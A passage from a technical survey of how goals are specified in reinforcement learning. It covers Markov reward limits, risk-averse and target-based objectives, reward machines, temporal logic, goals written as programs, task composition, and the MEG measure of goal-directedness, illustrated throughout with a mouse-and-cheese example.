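Economists usually model dislike of risk with a utility that rises more and more slowly as the total grows. Suppose Alice values a run at the square root of the total cheese the mouse eats, with no discounting. The first unit is worth $\sqrt{1} = 1$, and the second adds only $\sqrt{2} - 1 \approx 0.41$. As in the earlier case of appetite, a Markov reward can't match these values unless the state records how much the mouse has eaten.

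The best action can also depend on the past. Suppose the mouse can take one unit for certain or gamble on an even chance of three units or nothing. If it hasn't eaten yet, the certain unit gives utility 1 and the gamble gives $0.5\sqrt{3} \approx 0.87$. If it has already eaten one unit, the certain unit gives $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ and the gamble gives $0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 1 = 1.5$. So the mouse should take the certain unit in the first case and gamble in the second, even if it is standing in the same place.

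Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov rewards share a discount of at least 0.5 and put all conceivable trajectories in the same order, then one return equals a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Taking the square root of every return keeps the order but doesn't fit this form, so no Markov reward can produce the square-rooted returns. The same argument rules out the other standard risk-averse utilities, including the logarithmic, quadratic and exponential ones.

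They leave open whether the discount has to be at least 0.5, but the theorem needs some lower limit. Suppose three actions earn 0, 1 and 2, and the discount is 0.1. Of any two runs, the one that earns more at the first step where their rewards differ then has the higher return. Rewards of 0, 1 and 1.5 put the runs in the same order, but multiplying the original returns by one constant and adding another can't produce the new returns.

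Exponential utility is expressible if the total is undiscounted and each transition may have its own discount. If $G$ is the total still to come after a reward of $r$, then

$$1 - e^{-(r+G)} = (1 - e^{-r}) + e^{-r}\,(1 - e^{-G})$$

Maximising the expected exponential utility of total reward, $1 - e^{-G}$, where $G$ is the sum of the rewards $r$, is equivalent to maximising a Markov reward of $1 - e^{-r}$ with a discount of $e^{-r}$. The discount lies between 0 and 1 if no reward is negative. The equivalence holds because an agent with exponential utility makes the same choice between gambles however much reward it has already received.

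A risk-averse goal can also be expressible in some environments because of their structure. If the maze branches like a tree and its paths never rejoin, there is only one way to reach each location, so a reward based on location can depend on the past. Skalse and Abate give little weight to this exception, because designing the reward requires detailed knowledge of the maze and the same reward would produce different behaviour in other environments.

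### Aiming for an amount

Alice may want the mouse to keep a steady weight. Each day, it can stay in its nest and eat nothing, turn left for 2 grams of food, or turn right for 6 grams. She wants an average of 3 grams, and ranks policies by how close they come:

$$-\,|v(\pi) - 3|$$

Here $v(\pi)$ is the average amount eaten. Always turning left misses the 3-gram target by 1 gram, and always turning right misses it by 3. A mouse that turns right with probability 0.25 and left otherwise averages exactly 3 grams. This policy should rank above the other two, but any single reward gives it a value between theirs. By Skalse and Abate's theorem, a reward could express this goal only if it were a multiple of the amount eaten. Such a reward fails because more food is better only up to 3 grams. If the target were at least 6 grams, the most the mouse can average, a reward for food would rank the policies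 correctly.

Some researchers design agents that pursue a target, or "aspiration", instead of a maximum. In a simple version, the agent works out the lowest and highest averages it could get after each action. It then chooses actions, at random if necessary, so that the target stays within reach, and adjusts the target as it learns what happened. Suppose the mouse goes to a pantry that is open half the time and, if it is open, can eat between 2 and 6 grams. The mouse can then average between 1 and 3 grams. A target of 2 grams is halfway up that range, so if the pantry is open, the mouse aims halfway up its new range, at 4 grams. Over all days, it averages $0.5 \times 4 = 2$ grams.

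*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) extends this approach to several quantities, and to acceptable ranges as well as exact targets. A target can also be the probability of an event, if that probability is achievable. The paper compares aspirations with satisficing, in which an agent accepts any result above a threshold. A satisficer that requires at least 3 grams of food would accept 6, whereas an agent with a target range of 2.5 to 3.5 grams would not. In Miura's terms, the satisficer has one lower bound, on the amount of food, and the target range adds a second, on the negative of that amount.

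A target for the average constrains any single day only loosely. The mouse could stay in its nest and go hungry on half the days, overeat on the others, and still average 3 grams. If Alice wants the mouse to eat about 3 grams every day, she should average each day's distance from the target. Always turning left then gives an average distance of 1 gram, and alternating between hunger and overeating gives 3 grams.

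### Goals about what the agent could do

Skalse and Abate also consider modal tasks, named after the philosophical term for claims about what is possible or necessary. One example is the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state", which requires the agent to keep a return route available even if it never uses it.

Suppose a flap separates the corridor from the cheese. In one maze it swings both ways, and in another it locks behind the mouse. Going through is acceptable in the first maze and forbidden in the second, so the reward has to depend on how the maze works as well as on where the mouse is and what it does. Skalse and Abate prove that an ordinary reward can express a modal task in any one known environment, but that no single reward can do so in all environments unless the task doesn't actually depend on what is possible.

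More memory doesn't help, because a mouse that goes through the flap, eats and never tries to leave has the same history in both mazes. Even a preference over whole histories can't distinguish the two cases. However, a designer who can see the latch could add its position to the state or penalise the mouse directly.

Such goals can make behaviour safer when the agent's training differs from its use. An agent trained in a simulation might learn that walking along the edge of a pit is harmless, because it never slips there. Skalse and Abate argue that the agent is better protected against errors in the simulation if it has learned to avoid places from which it could quickly fall in. They count existing methods for avoiding side effects as solutions to certain modal tasks.

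### What a larger state can fix

With the square-root goal, the mouse needs to know only how much it has eaten so far. If the state includes this amount, $c$, the reward can equal the change in utility, as the history-based reward did. The reward for eating the next unit is then $\sqrt{c+1} - \sqrt{c}$.

Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, develop this idea in general. They add a "stock" to the state, which is a running total of past rewards, rescaled to allow for discounting:

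$$c_{t+1} = \frac{c_t + r_{t+1}}{\gamma}$$

Suppose Alice wants to maximise the average of $f$, a function of the final total. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that she can reduce this goal to an ordinary reward on the larger state if multiplying every total by $\gamma$ leaves her preferences unchanged. For endless discounted runs, they also require a limit on how steep $f$ can be. The square root meets the first condition but is infinitely steep at 0, so their result covers it only for runs of limited length.

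The starting stock can also set a target. In one of their examples, an agent should collect exactly three apples. Its stock starts at −3, and each apple adds 1. With $f(c) = -|c|$, the first three apples each earn a reward of 1, and a fourth would earn −1. Starting at −2 instead makes the same agent collect two. They trained one agent this way on the video game Pong, and it could reach various specific scores on request.

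Another risk-averse goal is to maximise the average of the worst outcomes, known as conditional value-at-risk. Suppose a mouse gets nothing 5% of the time and 1 unit otherwise. Half of its worst 10% of runs yield nothing and half yield 1, so the average over that worst tenth is 0.5. This measure isn't the average of any fixed function of the total, but we can also calculate it by choosing a benchmark $b$ and penalising shortfalls:

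$$\max_b \left( b - \tfrac{1}{0.1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(b - G,\, 0)\big] \right)$$

With $b = 1$, this gives $1 - 10 \times 0.05 = 0.5$, as before. Once we have fixed the right benchmark, the agent only has to minimise its average shortfall, a goal that a reward on the larger state can express.

Adding a stock, or any other record of the past, doesn't help with a target or constraint on an average, because such goals violate independence. If the target is an average of 3 grams, and the mouse gets 2 grams by turning left and 6 by turning right, turning left is closer to the target. But if the mouse stays in its nest half the time, the averages fall to 1 and 3 grams, and turning right is better.

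Ávila Pires and colleagues also give a goal that no reward on the larger state can express. It treats every policy with any chance of a negative return as equally unacceptable, and all other policies as equally good. This violates independence because mixing the same bad outcome into an acceptable option and an unacceptable one makes them equally bad. Their method tracks the whole distribution of returns instead of only its average, and it can still optimise this goal if runs have limited length and no discounting.

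### Rejecting the preference or changing the objective

Bowling and colleagues discuss an agent that first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to receive 0 or 1. Its objective is the average total minus a multiple of the variance. With a multiple of 3, always choosing 1 scores 0.75, because the average is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward guarantees a total of 1, so it scores 1. The agent therefore has to remember the first reward, and they say that adding it to the state solves the problem. When a larger state doesn't help, we can question whether the preference is reasonable.

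That makes it possible to express the right policy, but the objective is still odd. An even chance of one piece of cheese has an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so it scores −0.25, while getting nothing scores 0. Under this objective, the mouse should turn down the chance, although it can't lose anything by taking it. This is a good reason to reject the variance penalty, particularly as the square root represents caution without this flaw.

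The constraint on average water is harder to dismiss. Suppose Alice tosses a coin to choose between B and C, and gets B. If she now applies the constraint afresh, she will switch to A. Her actual plan is then an even mix of A and C, which yields 0.5 units of cheese on average instead of 2.5. The usual argument for independence is that she does worse by her own standard because she can't stick to her plan. But if the tank is large and the mouse makes many trips, Alice can sensibly stick with B and expect later trips to refill the tank. Her real aim is probably to keep the tank from ever running dry. She could then add the water level to the state and penalise an empty tank, instead of constraining an average.

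The worst-case goal is easier to defend. Suppose the two rewards are the meals of two mice and there is only one piece of cheese. Alice may prefer tossing a coin to giving the cheese to either mouse outright, because the coin gives both an equal chance. This preference violates independence, but many people would consider it fair, not a mistake. In this case it makes more sense to keep the preference and give up the single reward.

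Reinforcement learning can still be used for these goals. Skalse and Abate point to existing algorithms for strict priorities, constraints and risk, and suggest that an agent could pursue any smooth combination of values by adjusting its policy in whichever direction improves the combination. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* is one of several works that replace the weighted sum of visits with a concave function of them, under which a mixture scores at least as well as the average of its parts. The worst-case and closeness-to-target scores are also concave, which is why mixed policies did so well on them. Abel and Ho list as an open question whether dynamic programming can be used for satisficing goals.

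## Writing goals with memory, logic or programs

No Markov reward can express the goal of dashing across exactly one of two rooms unless the state records whether the mouse dashed across the first, because that determines the right action in the second. Alice therefore needs to specify which facts about the past matter and how the reward depends on them. She can do this with a small state machine that tracks progress, a formula in temporal logic, or a program that scores a whole run.

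### Reward machines

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) combines a reward with a finite memory. A reward machine has a finite set of machine states $U$, a starting state $u_0$ and two rules. The update rule $\delta_u$ gives the next machine state from the current one and the events that have just happened. The reward rule $\delta_r$ gives the reward function that applies in the current machine state. A labelling function $L$ turns each step in the environment into a set of events, such as "dash" or "at the cheese".

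For the goal of exactly one dash, the machine has to record the first action and give a reward of 1 if the second action differs from it:

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | Wall | Wall first | 0 |
| Start | Dash | Dash first | 0 |
| Wall first | Wall | End | 0 |
| Wall first | Dash | End | 1 |
| Dash first | Wall | End | 1 |
| Dash first | Dash | End | 0 |

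With $\gamma = 0.9$, both policies with one dash are worth 0.9, and the other two are worth 0. The second room now counts as two states, "room 2, wall first" and "room 2, dash first", and a dash earns 1 in the first state and 0 in the second.

The same trick works for any reward machine. Suppose the agent is in environment state $s$ and machine state $u$, takes action $a$ and arrives in $s'$. The next machine state is $u' = \delta_u(u, L(s,a,s'))$ and the reward is $\delta_r(u)(s,a,s')$. Neither depends on anything that happened before the agent reached $s$ and $u$. The pairs $(s,u)$ are therefore the states of an ordinary Markov decision process, with transition probabilities

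$$p'\big((s',u') \mid (s,u), a\big) = \begin{cases} p(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } u' = \delta_u(u, L(s,a,s')) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Standard algorithms such as Q-learning can then find an optimal policy, provided the agent can see the machine state. Suppose a mouse tosses a coin in the first room and forgets the result. In the second room, a dash earns 1 on some days and 0 on others, and the mouse can't see anything that explains the difference. Its policy is worth only 0.45 whatever it does there.

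The memory has to be finite. A machine can check that the mouse eats exactly three pieces of cheese, because it only has to distinguish none, one, two, three and more. It can't check that the mouse visits the water exactly as often as the nest, because the difference between the two counts can grow without limit. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe this limit using regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text. A machine can make the reward depend on the past only through a finite number of such patterns. The "stock" that Ávila Pires and colleagues add to the state can take any value, but it records only a running total, while a machine can also record the order of events.

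Giving the agent the machine can also speed up learning. When the mouse keeps to the wall and then dashes, it earns 1, and it can work out from the machine that the same dash after an earlier dash would have earned 0, so it learns about both cases from one run. Toro Icarte and colleagues tested this method on a simulated cheetah-like robot that had to run back and forth between two points. By the end of training, the robot completed an average of 9 laps in 1,000 steps. A standard algorithm that was given the machine's state but didn't reuse experience this way was still no better than random after 30 million steps.

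### Shaping rewards by stage of the task

Potential-based shaping adds $F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to each reward. If every end state has potential 0, this changes every policy's value by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$, so the optimal behaviour stays the same. The designer still has to choose the potentials. Toro Icarte and colleagues calculate them by treating the reward machine as a small environment in which the agent can make any event happen, and setting each machine state's potential to minus its value in that environment.

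They illustrate this with a robot that must fetch coffee and deliver it to an office without breaking any decorations. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the potentials are −0.9 before it has the coffee, −1 afterwards and 0 at the end of the run. The robot then gets an extra 0.09 for each step without coffee and 0.1 for each step carrying it. It also gets an extra 0.9 for breaking a decoration before it has the coffee, since that ends the run. But wandering forever without coffee also adds $0.09 + 0.9 \times 0.09 + \dots = 0.9$, and delivering the coffee adds 0.9 to the original return. So breaking a decoration is still no better than wandering, and both are still worse than delivering.

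Shaping of this kind sped up Q-learning in grid worlds but didn't help in tasks with continuous movement.

### Temporal logic

Alice may find it easier to write a sentence than to design a machine. Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is a formal language for statements about endless runs, which computer scientists first used to check the behaviour of software and hardware. It combines basic facts, such as "at the cheese", with "and" ($\wedge$), "or" ($\vee$), "not" ($\neg$) and four operators for time. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, define them as follows:

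| Formula | Meaning | Example for the mouse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $\mathsf{X}\,a$ | $a$ is true at the next step | $\mathsf{X}\,\text{corridor}$: be in the corridor next |
| $\mathsf{G}\,a$ | $a$ is always true | $\mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{trap}$: never enter the trap |
| $\mathsf{F}\,a$ | $a$ is eventually true | $\mathsf{F}\,\text{cheese}$: reach the cheese at some point |
| $a\,\mathsf{U}\,b$ | $a$ stays true until $b$ becomes true, which it must | $\neg\text{cheese}\,\mathsf{U}\,\text{water}$: no cheese before water |

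"Eventually cheese, never the trap" becomes $\mathsf{F}\,\text{cheese} \wedge \mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{trap}$. The formula $\neg\text{trap}\,\mathsf{U}\,\text{cheese}$ requires the mouse to avoid the trap only until it reaches the cheese. Operators can also nest, so $\mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}\,\text{cheese}$ requires the mouse to keep returning to the cheese forever, while $\mathsf{F}\,\mathsf{G}\,\text{nest}$ requires it to settle in its nest eventually and stay there. Each run either satisfies a formula or doesn't, and the value of a policy is the probability that its run satisfies the formula.

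An LTL goal can conflict with discounting. Suppose one door leads straight to the cheese with probability 0.9 and otherwise to the trap. A second door is safe but sticks, and opens with probability 0.1 at each try. For the goal of eventually reaching the cheese, the second door is better, because a patient mouse is certain to succeed. With a reward of 1 for the cheese and $\gamma = 0.9$, however, the first door is worth 0.9 and the second only

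$$\frac{0.1}{1 - 0.9 \times 0.9} \approx 0.53$$

Raising $\gamma$ to 0.99 makes the second door worth 0.92, which solves the problem for this door. But if the door opens with probability 0.01, its value is 0.50, and a mouse maximising discounted reward would again take the risky one. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves that whatever reward and discount Alice chooses in advance, some transition probabilities make the wrong policy optimal, even if the reward may depend on the whole history.

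This doesn't contradict the Markov Reward Theorem of Bowling and colleagues, which allows a discount of exactly 1. If waiting has a discount of 1, and eating the cheese has a reward of 1 and a discount of 0, the value of a policy is the probability that the mouse ever eats. But adding "never the trap" to the goal breaks their fifth axiom. In a history without cheese, entering the trap leaves the utility at 0, but after the cheese it lowers the utility from 1 to 0. No discount on eating can turn a difference of 0 into a difference of 1, so the goal needs memory as well as a discount of 1 on waiting.

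A reward machine can supply the memory, with the states "no cheese yet", "cheese eaten" and "trapped". The machine gives 1 for every step in "cheese eaten" and 0 otherwise, and the mouse maximises its average reward over an endless run. That average is 1 if the mouse eventually eats and never enters the trap, and 0 if it fails at either. The expected average therefore equals the probability of satisfying the formula.

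*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) proves that a similar translation exists for every LTL formula. It also shows why the memory is necessary, using the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. After its visit, the car drives on the same road forever, so under a Markov reward it has the same long-run average as a car that never stopped. A machine that counts visits as "none", "one" or "more than one" can distinguish the two cars.

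The machine may also need more input than the events in the formula. Suppose the mouse's goal is to eat infinitely often, and it can choose between a 90% chance of getting cheese every day forever and a guarantee of cheese once a century. The guarantee is more likely to satisfy the formula. Alur and colleagues prove that any machine whose only input is whether there is cheese will sometimes give more reward for the frequent cheese. Le and colleagues avoid this by giving the machine the environment's states as input. It can then reward the mouse equally at every step for keeping to a loop that contains cheese, however long the loop is.

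### How hard temporal goals are to learn

A goal that can be stated exactly may still not be learnable. The usual standard for learnability is "probably approximately correct", or PAC, learning. For any tolerance $\epsilon$ and any failure probability $\delta$, the algorithm must find a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best, with probability at least $1-\delta$, after a number of samples that we can calculate in advance. Algorithms that meet this standard exist for discounted rewards. Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL goal is PAC-learnable if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether a run has succeeded. "Cheese within 30 steps" is therefore PAC-learnable, but "eventually cheese" and "never the trap" are not.

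Their argument uses two environments that look alike. Imagine a mouse with two levers. With probability $p$, one lever opens the way to the cheese, and with the same probability the other drops the mouse into the trap for good. Otherwise, nothing happens. Until something does happen, the mouse has no evidence about which lever is which, and can only guess. The chance of learning anything from $N$ pulls is $1-(1-p)^N$, which is under 10% for 100 pulls if $p$ is 0.001. To succeed with probability $1-\delta$, the mouse needs at least

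$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

pulls. With $\delta = 0.1$, that is 16 pulls if $p$ is 0.1, but 1,609 if $p$ is 0.001. Since nobody has told the mouse what $p$ is, no fixed number is enough.

A discounted goal avoids this difficulty because it gives little value to the distant future. If $p$ is 0.001 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, even the right lever is worth only about 0.01, so a mouse that guesses wrong loses almost nothing. If the goal is instead to reach the cheese eventually, the right lever succeeds with probability 1 and the wrong one with probability 0. Yang and colleagues also ran several existing algorithms in such environments and found that the algorithms needed far more samples as $p$ fell.

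The guarantee returns if the learner knows more about the environment. A lower limit on the transition probabilities is enough, because it bounds how long the mouse must try each lever. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) instead uses the time that runs take to show their long-term pattern, and its algorithm needs a number of samples polynomial in that time. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) gives sample guarantees for goals about returning to certain states again and again, provided the learner can try any action in any state without travelling there.

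Alternatively, Alice can accept a guarantee without a deadline. Le and colleagues showed in 2024 that an algorithm can approach the best policy for any LTL goal in the limit. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger result for goals of the form "eventually reach". At stage $k$, its algorithm assumes that no transition probability is below $1/2^k$, and it uses the same number for its tolerance and its failure probability. If the smallest probability is 0.001, the assumption becomes true at stage 10. The failure probabilities add up to a finite number, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail. Once the tolerance is smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best, every successful stage finds an exactly optimal policy. The algorithm therefore makes only finitely many mistakes, but a designer who doesn't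 know the smallest probability can't tell when it has made the last one.

### Goals as programs

Formulas and small machines don't come close to the variety of goals that people invent. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, mention a man who set out to park in every space of a supermarket car park. They propose representing such goals as programs that take a record of behaviour and return a score. A program for the mouse, loosely in their style, might be:

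```
trip:  once at water, then never in trap, until at cheese
score: 2 × (number of trips) − (number of dashes)
```

The first line could be a temporal formula, but the second counts and weighs what happened, which a yes-or-no formula can't do.

To collect real goals, Davidson and colleagues showed people a simulation of a child's bedroom full of toys and asked them to invent a single-player game. They translated each of the 98 games by hand into a small programming language. Each program has one part that describes how to play and another that gives the scoring rules. The games shared much of their structure. The five most common building blocks made up 47.5% of all occurrences, and three of those five together describe throwing a ball into a bin. But half of the 126 kinds appeared only once. People also relied on physical common sense. Their games often involved throwing balls and stacking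 blocks, but never stacking balls.

Davidson and colleagues then built a model to invent new games. It scores each program's fitness with a weighted sum of 89 features, such as the program's size, whether any of its conditions are redundant and how well its parts fit together. They set the weights by training the score to separate the human games from damaged versions, which they made by randomly regrowing parts of the programs. An evolutionary search then changes programs at random, sorts the results into niches by their general character and keeps the fittest program in each niche. Of the 2,000 games it produced, 1,889 scored higher than the least fit human game and exactly half scored higher than the median one.

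The search maximises the fitness score, so people's opinions of the games are a better test. Davidson and colleagues collected 892 ratings of individual games from 100 people, who did not know where the games came from. They rated the games on seven measures, including fun, creativity and how human-like they seemed. Generated games from niches that also contained a human game showed no statistically significant difference from human games on any measure. Raters found generated games from niches with no human example harder to understand, less fun to play and less human-like than human games. Some of these combined parts that made sense separately but had no common purpose, such as throwing golf balls and placing blocks.

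This is good evidence that programs can capture the kind of goal people invent for play, at least in one room full of toys. It is weaker evidence about goals in general, because the participants had to propose games with a score, and a goal such as being a good friend may have no scoring rule to translate into a program.

### Combining goals

Programs and formulas make it easy to combine goals. Alice can join "reach the cheese" and "avoid the trap" with an "and". Combining behaviours is harder. For example, Abel and Ho's rat missed both small cheeses when it averaged its two best paths. Toro Icarte and colleagues found a similar problem when they split a task into stages and trained a separate policy to finish each stage as fast as possible. The cheetah-like robot ran at full speed to each turning point and overshot it, which left it in a bad position for the next stage, and it managed only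 about 6 laps instead of 9.

*A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning* (Tasse et al., 2020) gives conditions under which an agent can combine solved tasks without further learning. The tasks must have the same states, actions and transitions, and the transitions must not be random. The tasks may differ only in which end states count as success, with no partial success. For each action, the agent must also learn a separate value for every possible end state.

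A maze with four end chambers shows why the destinations matter. The mouse knows how to reach cheese and how to reach a dry chamber, and now wants a dry chamber with cheese. The table gives the discounted value of heading for each chamber, with $\gamma = 0.9$.

| Chamber | First turn | Steps | Value for "cheese" | Value for "dry" | Smaller value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheese, wet | Left | 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
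| Cheese, dry | Right | 3 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Empty, dry | Left | 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Empty, wet | Right | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A mouse that knows only the value of each turn values left at 0.9 and right at 0.81 for both goals. Averaging the two goals' values for each turn, or taking the smaller one, sends it left, where no chamber has both properties. Taking the smaller value separately for each chamber sends it right. Taking the larger value for each chamber gives "cheese or dry", and reversing which chambers count gives "not". The mouse can use these two tasks to solve all 16 goals defined by which chambers are acceptable.

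*A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* (Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof, 2026) shows that the agent doesn't need to learn both tasks. It can learn the values for the goal where every chamber counts and the goal where none does, then choose between those values according to which chambers are acceptable. This works because the best route to a particular chamber is the same whatever the goal. In the paper's experiments, learning further tasks brought no improvement.

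They also give a counterexample with random transitions. Suppose the shortest path to the dry chamber with cheese runs along a ledge from which the mouse may slip into the empty dry chamber. The ledge is a good path if any dry chamber is acceptable, but a bad one if the mouse must reach cheese. The best way to head for one chamber therefore depends on which others are acceptable, so the agent may have to consider a number of policies that grows exponentially with the number of chambers.

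### Seventeen languages compared

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 formalisms for specifying a goal. They define a goal as a ranking of all policies that choose actions based only on the current state. One formalism is at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking that the other can. They determine whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs.

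No practical language is more expressive than all the others. Discounted reward machines, LTL and average reward can each express a ranking that the other two can't. The same is true of two other methods: applying a non-linear function to a policy's value, and adding a reward or penalty for how random the policy is.

Under LTL or average reward, a tiny change in a policy can change its value abruptly. Suppose a mouse should stay in its nest forever, and at each step leaves for good with probability $q$. The probability that it satisfies $\mathsf{G}\,\text{nest}$ is 1 if $q = 0$, but 0 for any $q > 0$. With a reward of 1 per step in the nest and $\gamma = 0.9$, the policy's discounted value falls only from 10 to 9.91 as $q$ rises from 0 to 0.001. Subramani and colleagues prove that the value under a discounted reward machine always changes gradually.

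Linear temporal logic (LTL) has no degrees of success. In a maze without randomness, each fixed policy either satisfies a formula or doesn't, so no single formula can rank cheese above a crumb and a crumb above nothing. Average reward is unaffected by anything that happens only at the beginning of an endless run, such as a single meal on the first day.

The languages at the top of their ordering are extremely general, such as a direct list of which policies are better than others. Some match others only with enormous specifications. One method that combines several rewards needs a separate reward for every transition, so a maze with ten squares and four actions needs 400. Subramani and colleagues argue that no language both expresses everything the others can and is straightforward to optimise. They proved the results about expressiveness, but they only suspect that the most expressive languages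 are impractical, and they leave the trade-off for future work.

### Choosing a language

The table suggests where to start, according to what the goal depends on.

| The goal depends on | Language | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The latest step | Markov reward | Can't refer to the past |
| A few facts about the past, such as order | Reward machine | More states to learn about |
| Whether something ever or always happens | Temporal logic | No sample guarantee without extra knowledge |
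| Counts and scores over a whole run | Program | May need unlimited memory |
| Which end states are acceptable | Boolean task algebra | Needs predictable transitions |
| Averages, limits or fairness | Constraints and other non-linear objectives | May need random policies |

It makes sense to use the simplest language that can express the goal, because simpler languages have better learning algorithms. A simpler language may be enough if the state includes more information, such as the mouse's hunger.

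All the languages that refer to events are weak in the same way: they rely on something else to detect the events. If the labelling function can't distinguish cheese from a plastic copy, then plastic satisfies the formula $\mathsf{F}\,\text{cheese}$, and making the formula more precise won't fix that. Alice should test the labels as carefully as the formula.

The most useful change to "eventually cheese, never the trap" is probably to add a deadline. "Cheese within 30 steps, and no trap in that time" has a sample guarantee, and a machine with about 60 states can track it by recording the step number and whether the mouse has eaten. The deadline has to cover the whole period Alice cares about, because entering the trap on step 31 doesn't violate the new goal.

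## Measuring from behaviour how goal-directed a system is

A goal written as a reward, a formula or a program describes what a system should do, but we usually have only the system's behaviour to tell us whether it pursues that goal. Most measures start from Dennett's idea that we may ascribe a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, discuss three of his examples. Supposing that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't help us predict its path, because we would still have to explain why it follows a curve, which Newton's laws predict directly. Ascribing a goal does help with AlphaGo's policy network, which can play Go well without looking ahead, because "it wants to win" is short and predicts a great deal, while a mechanical description would list a vast number of seemingly arbitrary weights. A thermostat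 lies in between, since "heat when the room is below 20 degrees" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. In the paper's example, a mouse stands in the middle of a short corridor, with cheese equally likely to be at either end. The mouse observes which end has the cheese and then goes left or right. MEG is calculated in four steps.

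1. Draw a causal model. The side the cheese is on ($S$) influences the mouse's choice ($D$), and both influence whether it gets the cheese ($T$).
2. Propose a utility, such as 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
3. For each average utility the mouse could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it.
4. Choose whichever of these policies best predicts the mouse's actual choices, and subtract the score of a random guess.

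The third step allows for mice that pursue the cheese imperfectly. It uses the most random policy, the one with maximum entropy, to avoid assuming anything beyond the level of success. A mouse could get the cheese 80% of the time by always succeeding on the left and succeeding 60% of the time on the right, but wanting cheese gives us no reason to expect that pattern. With a single decision, the most random policies have the form

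$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d,s]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d',s]}}$$

where $\beta$ measures how reliably the mouse chooses the better option. If $\beta$ is 0, it tosses a coin, and as $\beta$ grows, it heads for the cheese more and more often. With $|D|$ options to choose from, the score is

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log \pi_\beta(D \mid S) - \log \tfrac{1}{|D|}\right]$$

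Suppose the mouse heads for the cheese 80% of the time, so its average utility is $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$. The best prediction has $\beta = \log 2$, which gives the cheese side a probability of $2/(2 + \tfrac12) = 0.8$. Under this prediction, the average log-probability of the mouse's choices is $0.8 \log 0.8 + 0.2 \log 0.2 = -0.50$. A random guess scores $\log \tfrac12 = -0.69$, so MEG is 0.19. If the mouse always heads for the cheese, the best prediction gives that choice a probability of 1 and scores 0, so MEG is 0.69.

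| Mouse | How often it heads for the cheese | MEG for cheese |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 0 |
| Always turns right | 50% | 0 |
| Usually heads for the cheese | 80% | 0.19 |
| Always heads for the cheese | 100% | 0.69 |
| Always avoids the cheese | 0% | 0.69 |

MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. Over ten trials, the perfect mouse's behaviour favours the cheese hypothesis by a factor of $2^{10}$, or about 1,000. For the 80% mouse, the factor is typically $e^{1.93}$, or about 7.

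MEG has three proven properties. The first is that multiplying the utility by any number except 0, or adding a constant, leaves MEG unchanged. A simpler method that fixed $\beta$ at 1 would lack this property. Its score for predicting the perfect mouse's choices would be −0.13 under the original utility and −0.018 under a doubled one, so the same mouse would look more goal-directed just because the utility was doubled. The second is that MEG is at least 0, and at most the sum of $\log |D|$ over all the decisions. A random policy scores 0, and a policy scores the maximum if it is the unique best or unique worst policy. The third is that MEG is 0 for any utility that the system's decisions cannot affect. For example, a mouse that can't influence the weather has no goal-directedness towards sunshine, even if its behaviour is very regular.

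If we don't know what the mouse wants, we can compute MEG for many utilities and take the highest score. We then have to restrict what the utilities may depend on. If they may depend on the mouse's own movements, every mouse with fixed habits gets the maximum score, for the same reason that every policy maximises some reward. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by choosing target variables, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, that don't include its actions.

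Immediate outcomes can be good targets to measure even when the system's real goal is distant. If the mouse's choices affect the cheese only through where it stands at step 3, MEG for its position at step 3 is at least as high as MEG for the cheese. By the same theorem, if a system's actions can affect next week's outcomes only through tomorrow's, the system is at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's outcomes as towards next week's.

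### Testing MEG in a grid world

For longer tasks, MacDermott and colleagues find the best $\beta$ by adjusting it repeatedly, raising it if the real policy earns more utility than the model policy and lowering it if the real policy earns less. They tested this in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which an agent has to reach a corner without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. The goal corner is worth 10, the cliff −10 and every other square −1.

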